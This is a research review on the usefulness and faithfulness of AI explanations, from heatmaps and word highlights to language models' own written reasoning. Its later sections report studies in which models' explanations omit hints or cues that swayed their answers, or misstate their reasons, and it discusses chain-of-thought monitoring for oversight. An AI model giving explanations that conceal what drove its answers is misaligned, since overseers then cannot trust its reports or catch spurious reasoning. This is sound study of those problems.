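Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran the hotel experiment. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Their results include an example of every combination of faithful or unfaithful with helpful or unhelpful, if "helpful" means that people were more accurate than with AI-only support:

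| | Helpful | No clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Highlights on the words with the most weight in the model | Heatmaps from the model that predicted the ages |
| Unfaithful | Highlights on random words | Random heatmaps, and heatmaps from a different model |

### Random highlights on hotel reviews

Half of Lai and Tan's 1,600 reviews were genuine, and crowdworkers had invented the rest. The model was linear rather than deep, which makes it easy to explain faithfully, by highlighting the ten words in a review that have the largest weights. The model was right about 87 per cent of the test reviews. Each version of the display had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each:

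| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan also showed some people the label with random words highlighted. Guo and colleagues re-analysed the data and estimated that, compared with the label alone, the real highlights raised accuracy by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.13) and the random ones by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). The intervals overlap, so the real highlights may have been only slightly better than the random ones, if at all.

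Random highlights could help because people were no better than chance on their own, so they gained from anything that made them follow the model more often. They followed it on 78.7 per cent of reviews with the real highlights and 73.4 per cent with the random ones. The model was right 87 per cent of the time. If people with the real highlights had chosen at random which labels to follow, they would have been right on 71.2 per cent of reviews (0.787 × 0.87 from following correct labels, plus 0.213 × 0.13 from rejecting incorrect ones). Their actual accuracy was 72.5 per cent, so they needed almost no ability to tell the model's correct labels from its incorrect ones. Even falsely telling people that the model was only 50 per cent accurate made them follow it more than telling them nothing about its accuracy.

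The real highlights may also have taught people something. People who saw them without the model's label did slightly better than people who saw only the review. One participant noticed that the deceptive review in a training example used "my" and "I" the most, and looked for the same pattern elsewhere. But there is little sign that the real highlights helped people recognise the model's mistakes. People followed correct labels more often than incorrect ones in all five displays that Lai and Tan checked, but the difference was statistically significant in only two, one of which had random highlights.

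### Heatmaps on faces

Chu and colleagues recruited 1,058 people online. Everyone who had the model's help saw predictions from the same network, and some also saw a heatmap. The real heatmaps tended to highlight the eyes and lines on the face. Another set came from a second network that had learned to use the background. The researchers had trained it on photographs whose background brightness varied with the person's age. The random heatmaps highlighted spots near the edge of the picture, whatever it showed.

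| What people saw | Average error, in years |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 10.0 |
| The network's prediction | 8.4 |
| The prediction and a real heatmap | 8.0 |
| The prediction and a heatmap from the second network | 8.5 |
| The prediction and a random heatmap | 8.7 |

The prediction helped, but none of the heatmaps made a significant difference to accuracy beyond that. The real heatmaps seemed to help by 0.4 years, which the experiment could have missed, though it was large enough to detect a difference of one year. People who saw no heatmap, but were introduced to the network as a teammate called Pat, also had an average error of 8.0 years.

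The results probably differ from those for the hotel reviews because people in the hotel study had more to gain by following the model. They were guessing, and the model was far more accurate. In the age study, people who saw only the prediction were already about as accurate as the network, which had an average error of 8.5 years, so following it more closely would have gained them little.

The real heatmaps may not have been faithful. Chu and colleagues computed them with integrated gradients, one of the methods that Hooker and colleagues found no better than chance at locating informative pixels. A better test would use models that people can read directly, since their explanations are faithful by construction. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) cites studies by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues and by Bell and colleagues in which people's decisions did not differ significantly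 whether they used such models or black boxes with after-the-fact explanations.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant when someone has to make a single decision.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. Suppose an AI system's answer is that there is a way through, and its explanation highlights a path. Finding a path might take several minutes, but anyone can trace the highlighted one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the explanation misrepresents how the system found the path. Fok and Weld point out that people often do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it. The argument is an unfaithful account of their reasoning, but others can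 still use it to check the answer.

A list of every weight in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. Many other explanations fail because they concern the model's reasoning rather than the answer. If a system answers a factual question and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it classifies a product review as positive and highlights "beautiful", the reader learns what influenced the model, but the review as a whole could still be negative. A heatmap over a lung mass is more like the highlighted word in the review.

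Fok and Weld compared results from 29 decision tasks in earlier research. Explanations clearly led to human-AI synergy in only five of them, meaning that people and the system did better together than either did alone. In all five, which included trivia questions and mazes, the explanations helped people check the answer. In three other tasks, people achieved synergy both with and without explanations, so the explanations may not have been responsible.

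The random highlights are not a counterexample to this thesis, because synergy is a stricter standard than an accuracy gain over AI-only support. People who saw the highlights became more accurate, but the model alone would still have done better. Fok and Weld think that explanations in such experiments mostly persuade people to trust a model that is more accurate than they are, and that the same persuasion would do harm if the model were less accurate.

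They also accept that verification comes in degrees. A highlighted path that runs through a wall shows that the system's reasoning was wrong, but there might still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest path, one highlighted path is of little use, but showing the shortest path to each exit would let people compare them. For some decisions, the available information doesn't settle the answer, so no explanation could let a judge verify, for example, that a defendant will reoffend.

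### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) ran five maze experiments with 731 people for *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They started from the idea that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the likely benefit. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task from scratch. In many earlier experiments, the explanations hadn't made checking much easier. Reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question, for instance, takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

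Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. They saw a suggestion that was right 80 per cent of the time, and some also saw the path to the suggested exit drawn on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path crossed a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve unaided, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Vasconcelos and colleagues then gave the same information as a list of directions ("left, left, up, right"), which people had to trace onto the maze. Over-reliance was no lower than with the suggestion alone.

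Making the error obvious had the largest effect. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also relied less on wrong suggestions when they could earn 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. This effect of pay is hard to reconcile with the view that over-reliance is an unavoidable bias.

These experiments support the claim that easy checking helps, but they can't show whether faithfulness matters. The researchers wrote the suggestions and explanations themselves, so there was no AI computation for the explanations to represent or misrepresent. Mazes also make errors unusually easy to spot, because no legal path leads to a wrong exit and so every wrong suggestion had to come with a visible fault. In medicine, a sensible explanation can accompany a wrong diagnosis, such as when a highlighted mass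 looks malignant but turns out to be a scar.

### Help without verification

Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without letting anyone check the answer. They argue that Fok and Weld's thesis holds only if an explanation has to reveal the true state directly, a condition that leaves out how explanations, outputs and other information vary together. Suppose a physician learns that the network is often wrong on films from one scanner. She can't use this to verify any diagnosis, but it may lead her to give more weight to her own examination of the patient, which isn't part of the network's input. Her decisions could then be better than either the network's or those she would make alone.

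For the hotel data, Guo and colleagues calculated how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the explanation without reading the review. With either the real highlights or the two similar reviews, the reasoner would have achieved 40 to 50 per cent of the improvement possible from the full text. The rest could come only from the review itself, so an explanation that helped people read the review better could in principle help them more than the information it contains would on its own.

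The objection is right about the word "only", but it may not affect most of Fok and Weld's examples. They could reply that knowing which scanner produced a film is a weak form of verification, since it changes how likely the answer is to be right. If that counts, their thesis holds but is much weaker, because any useful explanation would count as verifying something. The stronger version, that people need to be able to check the particular answer, is a good guide to which explanations have worked so far, but other kinds could still help.

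### Making people do some of the work

If people over-rely on AI systems because checking takes effort, another solution is to make that effort harder to avoid. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and one example is making people wait before they see the system's explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and Malaya (2021) compared three such designs with two ordinary kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance more, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that the designs also made people follow the system less when it was right. Measuring over-reliance alone is therefore misleading, because a display that made people ignore the system completely would eliminate over-reliance.

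A more recent approach is to leave out part of the explanation. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network of points and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. The partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions.

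A partial explanation can still save people most of the work. Fok and Weld guessed that highlighting 90 per cent of a path through a maze would be enough to help people, because they would have to find only the last stretch themselves. This need not contradict the maze experiments, in which making explanations harder to use removed their benefit, because written directions made every step of checking laborious.

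Buçinca and Malaya found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from such designs, and *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) reports similar differences in the work on partial explanations. The people who most need encouragement to check may therefore benefit least.

### Explanations that match what people believe

When people can't check an answer, they may judge an explanation by whether it agrees with what they already know. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues studied this with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023). Participants saw images with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score between 0 and 1, and decided whether to recommend the model. The score was supposed to show how often a simple model behind the explanation agreed with the network on slightly altered versions of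 the image.

Han and colleagues used imaginary models. They drew the highlights themselves, over either a relevant or an irrelevant region of the image, and assigned faithfulness scores that were either very high, such as 0.95, or very low, such as 0.05. They told participants that every model was 97 per cent accurate. Doctors were the experts on chest X-rays. Students took a short lesson, which the doctors did not get, and became the experts on telling male from female monarch butterflies.

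In both cases, the experts' trust depended much more on whether the highlight covered the right region than on the faithfulness score. Non-experts tended to rely on the faithfulness score, although not all of those results were statistically significant. The study measured recommendations, not diagnoses, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have treated patients worse.

The doctors were partly right. If an explanation has a faithfulness score of 0.95 and highlights a region outside the lungs, the model probably relies on something irrelevant, and a doctor has good reason to reject it. Someone who went by the score alone would recommend it. But if the score is 0.05, the highlight is nearly worthless as evidence about the model, wherever it falls. The doctors' mistake was to trust a model more because of a sensible highlight that had little to do with it. Using an explanation as evidence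 about a model requires knowing whether it is faithful and whether what it describes makes sense.

An explanation can be very appealing even when nobody has tried to make it faithful. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plain reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long or gushing ones. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained its answers. The researchers did not ask ChatGPT to reproduce the reasoning behind its classification, and their second set of instructions asked for a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation.

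Another 166 people compared the written explanations with ones that highlighted the words that most influenced a separate classifier. They found the written explanations easier to understand and trust, and more helpful for making decisions. Naveed and colleagues suggest that the highlights mean little to ordinary users because real and fake reviews use much the same words.

That is a fair criticism of word highlights, but the study measured opinions, not whether people became better at spotting fakes. ChatGPT had also classified all the reviews correctly, so there were no errors for people to catch. The cues may be poor, too. Several interviewees described being fooled by them, and Lai and Tan's participants, who presumably used similar ones, did no better than chance on hotel reviews. An explanation built from people's existing beliefs will be easy to understand, but it could also confirm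 wrong beliefs.

Explanations can also mislead by design. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed in 2020 that misleading explanations could make people trust a bad model more. In a 2023 blog post, Jessica Hullman recounts a talk in which the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg considered a lender that doesn't want applicants to know why it refused them. Because different methods give very different explanations of the same decision, the lender could pick one that is faithful by some definition but still hides important information.

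### When the cases change

People who care only about accurate decisions still have a reason to want faithful explanations. An accuracy gain measured on familiar cases can disappear when the cases change, and an unfaithful explanation won't help them predict when that will happen.

Suppose that physicians are right about 75 per cent of patients by themselves. The X-ray network is right about 90 per cent of films from their hospital, partly because it uses the text marker in the corner, but only 60 per cent of films without a marker. With the risk score alone, the physicians follow the network for half of their patients and their own judgement for the rest. Adding an unfaithful heatmap that always highlights the lungs persuades them to follow it for 70 per cent. If they can't tell which scores are wrong, their accuracy will be:

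| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Films with the marker | 82.5% | 85.5% |
| Films without it | 67.5% | 64.5% |

In an experiment at the hospital, the heatmap would raise accuracy by 3 points. If the hospital then bought a scanner that didn't print markers, the same heatmap would lower accuracy by 3 points. A faithful heatmap would have highlighted the marker, and the hospital could have fixed the network before changing scanners.

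A faithful explanation that reveals a bad cue helps only if someone notices the cue. In Chu and colleagues' study, people did not trust the predictions significantly less when the heatmap came from a network that relied on the background. One participant described the highlights as "totally out of whack, like on the wall", but on average people rated these heatmaps 5.05 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study, however, tended to reject models with highlights in irrelevant places. A faithful explanation may alert people to a bad cue only if they know the subject and are judging the model rather than a single answer.

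Fok and Weld exclude the work of developers and auditors from their claim that faithfulness hardly matters. In a small test of explanations for auditing, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. They then asked a third model, standing in for a human auditor, to say which kind of model had produced a text. Some of these simulated auditors also saw descriptions of the most active patterns inside the model that produced the text. Descriptions of one or two patterns made no difference, but five raised accuracy by 0.04. An ideal reasoner could have got nearly all the available information from three patterns, so the simulated auditors were using the explanations badly. The experiment did not include random or misleading patterns, so it does not show how much of the gain depended on faithfulness.

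Faithfulness on familiar cases doesn't guarantee faithfulness on new ones, either. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves a result about explanations that are themselves simplified models. Suppose that such an explanation predicts outcomes about as well as the original model on familiar cases, with an average difference in error of at most ε. Suppose also that there is some group of cases on which its error is higher than the original's by at least δ. If a share λ of future cases is drawn specially from that group, and the rest are like the familiar ones, then the explanation's extra error will be at least

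λδ − ε

With δ = 0.4 and ε = 0.01, the extra error reaches 0.03 when 10 per cent of cases come from the troublesome group. An explanation could therefore match the X-ray network on almost every film in the hospital's archive and still misrepresent what it does with films from a new scanner. The result doesn't apply to narrower claims, such as "removing the marker from this film lowers the score by 0.3", which don't cover other films. But such claims are also a weaker basis for deciding whether the network is safe to use elsewhere.

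### Could monitoring do the same job?

A hospital could instead track how often the network and its physicians are right. If accuracy fell after the new scanner arrived, the hospital would know that something was wrong without needing an explanation. A commenter on Hullman's post described the more general view that in high-stakes medicine, researchers should test AI predictions in well-designed clinical trials rather than try to explain them. A developer could also discover the problem before the scanner changed, without a heatmap, by running the network on films from other hospitals or cropping out the markers.

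So monitoring a network's accuracy can reveal a spurious cue even without a faithful explanation. In the example, a fall from 90 to 60 per cent would be obvious, because the network would make about 20 errors among 50 patients instead of 5.

Smaller problems are much harder to detect. If only 2 per cent of films lacked a marker, the network's overall accuracy would fall from 90 to 89.4 per cent. Even with 10,000 known outcomes, chance would typically move the measured accuracy by about 0.3 points, so a fall of 0.6 would be only just noticeable. The hospital could find the problem sooner by counting errors separately for films with and without markers, but it would need a reason to divide them that way. A heatmap that highlighted the marker would give it that reason, and the separate counts would then show whether the network made more errors on films without markers.

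Monitoring also requires the hospital to learn the outcomes, and it may never learn them for patients who don't have a biopsy. A network that gave low scores to sick patients because their films had no marker could look accurate for months, until some of those patients came back with symptoms.

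## Do language models' explanations of their own answers reveal how they decide?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one word or word fragment at a time. A hospital that suspects such a model of relying on something like the text marker can ask it to explain its answers. The explanations usually read well, but it is much harder to establish that they accurately describe how the model reached those answers.

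### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A program computes a heatmap from the network, but a language model generates a written rationale as it does any other text, by choosing a likely continuation of what came before. The rationale can therefore be convincing even if its reasons had nothing to do with the answer, as with the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

The order of the two matters. Sun distinguishes models that answer first and explain afterwards from models that explain first. If *x* is the question, *ŷ* the answer and *z* the explanation, the two procedures are:

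answer first: *ŷ* ~ p(*ŷ* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*)

explanation first: *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*), then *ŷ* ~ p(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*)

The symbol ~ means the model samples the item on the left using its probabilities given whatever follows the bar. A justification written after the answer cannot have influenced it, although it may still correctly describe what caused the answer. Reasoning written before the answer, known as chain of thought, can influence it because the reasoning becomes part of the model's input. But the model may already be likely to give a particular answer and write steps that lead to it.

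Many current systems produce long reasoning, then a short answer with a few reasons. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the answer. It reports that in 55.4 per cent of these cases the reasoning referred to the hint but the answer did not, and that in another 11.8 per cent neither did. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases. The counts rely on keywords, so they may include passing references to a hint.

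### Predicting the model

Researchers can test an explanation without looking inside the model by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do, a property called simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people study explained examples and then predict the model's outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

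Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers to altered questions correctly 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 78 per cent of the time with them. The simulatability gain is 8 percentage points. Without explanations the observer was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the explanations removed 8/30, or 27 per cent, of the errors:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

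The same 8-point gain would matter more to an observer who started at 90 per cent accuracy, because it would remove 80 per cent of their errors.

This measures faithfulness by an accuracy gain, but the accuracy is about the model and not about the world. Suppose a model wrongly assumes that nobody under 40 has heart disease, and its explanations state this rule. A reader could then predict its answers for young patients perfectly, including the wrong ones. The explanations would get an excellent score, and a physician who believed them would miss sick patients. (Li uses "faithfulness" for closeness to the true relationships in the data, and by that standard the same explanations would fail.)

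Hase and Bansal took care to prevent people from scoring well for the wrong reasons. They kept the explained examples separate from the test items, so that an explanation couldn't give away the answer. They compared each person's predictions with the ones that person had made earlier, after seeing the same examples without explanations. And they balanced the test items between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because otherwise people could do well by working out the true answer and ignoring the model.

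The explanations mostly didn't help people predict a model's answers. Hase and Bansal tested five methods with 32 trained undergraduates, who predicted how neural networks would classify film reviews and census records. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 points, from an average of 71 per cent. When the students had to predict a model's answer to an altered input, explanations based on similar examples raised accuracy by 9.5 points, from an average of 63 per cent. These were the only two significant results in 20 comparisons, and one would be expected by chance. However, the experiment was small enough to miss moderate gains. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

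### Eighteen models explain themselves

Language models did better in a much larger test. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from five families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on records from six datasets, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to leave. A seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit. The models sometimes explained before answering and sometimes after.

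For each question, the researchers found a similar one in the same dataset, usually a real record that differed in one or two features. Five other language models then predicted how the first model would answer it. They always saw the original question and answer, and they made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations helped for every model. The table shows the models with the smallest and largest gains, and three of the leading models of the time:

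| Model that explained itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28% |

The smallest models gave the least informative explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations were not reliably more informative. Inconsistency in the models' answers was not the main reason the explanations fell short. For Qwen 3 32B, the explanations removed 36 per cent of the prediction errors, while a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have removed 78 per cent.

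Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The label may overstate the harm in other cases, since it applies even if the predictors were already wrong before they read the explanation.

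The results also varied widely between tasks. Explanations removed 43 per cent of the errors on diabetes questions but only 6 per cent on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models made predictions worse. On the income questions, changes to education made misleading explanations more common but changes to sex or race did not, which counts against the suspicion that models conceal their use of those two features. Mayne and colleagues think that the models mostly describe poorly how they use the features that matter to the task.

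The short explanations shown to users were more informative than the Qwen models' long reasoning, perhaps because the predictors had to find the relevant points in 722 words of reasoning instead of 135 words of explanation. This is consistent with the finding that answers often omit hints, because a summary of the main factors can be very useful for predicting ordinary cases and still leave out an unusual influence.

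### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

An explanation could help a predictor without containing any inside information. Any sensible account of heart disease would remind it which features matter. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Errors removed by the model's own explanation | Errors removed by another model's explanation |
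|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better than other models' explanations in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, even when the other models were stronger. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude listed low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors were right when given the model's own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

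Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences in the table support this, but explanations by outsiders provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of the gain doesn't require access to the computation being explained. Even the rest might not come from self-observation. A model that has learned to associate short tenure with quitting will tend both to decide on that basis and to write about it, so its explanation can match its decision without the model having observed how it decided.

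The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The predictors expected the answer to change too often. When it stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change 39 per cent of the time without explanations and 20 per cent with them. The two strongest predictors made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. So some of the measured gain comes from correcting a weakness in the predictor, just as a heatmap's effect on biopsy decisions depends on the physician.

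Using language models as observers brings further problems. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked models to predict the outputs of text classifiers. Half of the outputs were wrong, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored over 70 per cent without seeing any explanation or any example of the classifier's behaviour, so they shared at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Adding explanations changed their predictions very little. When the researchers hid the category names to prevent this, the best "explanation" merely revealed the hidden names.

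Mayne and colleagues compared predictions made with and without explanations, which keeps the predictor's own knowledge from counting as a gain. When an explanation accompanies the output to be predicted, it can also give that output away, and this needs a separate correction. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) sorts explanations by whether a predictor can guess the output from the explanation alone, calculates the gain in each group and gives both groups equal weight. If 80 of 100 explanations give away the output and produce an average gain of 20 points, and the other 20 produce no gain, the ordinary average is 16 points but the adjusted average is 10.

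### Hints that models don't mention

The best-known evidence against models' explanations comes from experiments that plant a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular option. When the model switches to that option, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and patterns in the position of correct answers swayed models without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that the company's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an influential hint only 25 per cent of the time, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

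Newer results vary widely. Young tested 12 models with freely available weights and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Across all models, the rate was 53.9 per cent for hints that appealed to the user's opinion. These figures depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint, and three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

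Whether a model's explanation mentions an influence also depends on how the model received it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a person's preferences, for example on a vote about resettling refugees. The information appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and either as a plain summary or as raw emails and notes. When the answer followed the preference, every model's explanation was more likely to state that the answer was being tailored if the preference came in the user's message rather than from a tool, and if it came as a summary rather than as raw text.

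Mayne and colleagues object that hint tests become uninformative as models get harder to sway. This may be true of questions with a right answer. But on questions about matters such as politics and ethics, where a model has less reason to keep to one answer, Gema and colleagues' models still followed the preference in 43 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on how they received it.

A model's explanations may become more faithful without its answers becoming more accurate. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) describes a test in which a misleading suggestion led a model to give the suggested wrong answer for 43 of 49 images. The model's explanations left out the suggestion in 39 of those cases. When the text attributed the suggestion to an earlier annotator who might be mistaken, that number fell to 5, but the model still made 43 errors.

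### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Every readable explanation leaves something out, so the steps in an explanation that omits the hint may still be true. In their own hint tests, at least 80 per cent of explanations failed, but many of these passed other tests of faithfulness.

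They also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance for the model Gemma 3 4B rose to nearly 90 per cent with 16 responses. It stayed below 50 per cent for the two other models. When the hint was hidden in formatting or metadata, extra responses made little difference.

This shows that Gemma can produce text that mentions the professor, but it is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If each response had the same 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would give about a 90 per cent chance that at least one did. The omitted hint matters because the model would have given a different answer without it. An explanation of why an X-ray system called for a biopsy may contain only true statements, but if the text marker changed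 the decision, an explanation that omits it doesn't reveal how the system decided.

### Six tests that disagree

Other tests alter the reasoning or the model instead of planting a hint. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, a study that forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, compared six of them:

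| Test | What the researcher does | Sign of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Inserts an error in one step and lets the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the first part and lets the model continue | The answer stays the same |
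| CC-SHAP | Measures how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the reasoning | The contributions match |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget the content of a step | The answer changes |

If all six tests measured one property, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three small models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Training on one of the first four tests in the table improved the score on another of the four in only 96 of 144 comparisons. Training on unlearning improved scores on the other tests more often, in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, because the added-mistakes test rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning and the paraphrasing test rewards it for ignoring them.

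The tests also differ in whether researchers look for the reasoning in the written explanation or in the model's weights. Suppose a model writes that Paris is the capital of France and then answers a question that depends on this. If a researcher replaces the sentence with dots, the answer will probably stay the same, because the fact is still in the weights. If she makes the model unlearn the fact, the answer may change. If it does, the sentence fails the first test but passes the second, and both results are correct.

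Sun's thesis reports objections to each approach. Making a model forget irrelevant or shuffled content can also change its score substantially, so unlearning may partly measure general damage to the model. Tests that compare the reasoning with selected signals inside the network may capture only part of the computation. Some researchers have built tasks whose output shows which intermediate steps must have occurred, but success on these tasks may not carry over to ordinary questions, where nobody can observe the model's true reasoning to decide which test is right.

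Better scores may even come from more coherent writing. Before training, one model chose "a spa trip" as a good way to improve health but wrote that a spa trip might not improve health. After training, it gave the same answer and connected the trip with rest. Sun and colleagues found that most gains on the tests that alter the text came from this kind of agreement between reasoning and answer. The more coherent explanation doesn't show that the model chose the spa trip because of rest.

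### Prediction or causation

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a reasoning step as faithful only if activity inside the model encodes the step's content and this encoding causally contributes to the output.

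An explanation can meet one definition and fail another because, as Rudin argued, two methods can produce the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose a model answers addition problems from a memorised table but explains that it adds the units and carries the one. The explanation would have perfect simulatability even though it is false.

The gap is smaller when the explanation describes which inputs mattered. If an explanation names the lung mass but the network used the text marker, an observer will predict well only while masses and markers occur together. An altered film with the mass and no marker would expose the error. Testing enough such alterations amounts to testing a causal claim about the inputs, so the choice of test cases is crucial. Mayne and colleagues used real records to avoid absurd combinations of features, but in real records, features such as a junior position and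 low pay seldom occur separately.

Causal evidence about the inside of a model is harder to get. Li and colleagues found that they could tell from a model's internal activity whether its analysis of computer code identified a vulnerability. But a program that read only the text could tell equally well, so the activity might only have reflected the words the model was processing. Suppressing the relevant pattern of activity changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11. This is some evidence that the pattern plays a causal role, but the difference was of only borderline statistical significance.

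Several of the tests above measure whether the written reasoning affected the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) does this by inserting errors into the reasoning, and finds that the reasoning's influence varies with task difficulty. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that far fewer of a model's written steps affect the answer when the model receives a hint. But text can affect an answer and still be a poor account of it. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could still transmit part of the hint's effect, presumably because the hint had shaped the argument.

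How much this matters depends on what the explanation is used for. A loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would change the model's answer needs only a correct prediction. A developer who wants to stop a model from using some piece of information has to know what determines the answer, or she may remove the wrong thing.

Researchers can also train models to be predictable. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models when another model could use their reasoning to predict their answers to altered questions. For questions with and without a planted hint, they rewrote unhelpful reasoning to state the hint's influence and trained the model on the result. The predictor's score for detecting the influence of hints rose by 35 points. The same kind of training raised accuracy by only about 2 points on more varied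 alterations, such as asking about a different entity or reversing the question. The improvement also did not extend to hints against an option instead of for it. If the models had learned to report whatever influenced them, the direction of the hint should have made little difference.

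## Does an accurate system need explanations at all?

Because explanations are hard to verify and add little to decision accuracy on average, a hospital might do without them and rely on the X-ray network's track record. Several philosophers have defended this position. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) says they all hold that people may use a sufficiently accurate system even when the stakes are high and nobody can explain its outputs. He disagrees, mainly because a model's accuracy can differ greatly from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it.

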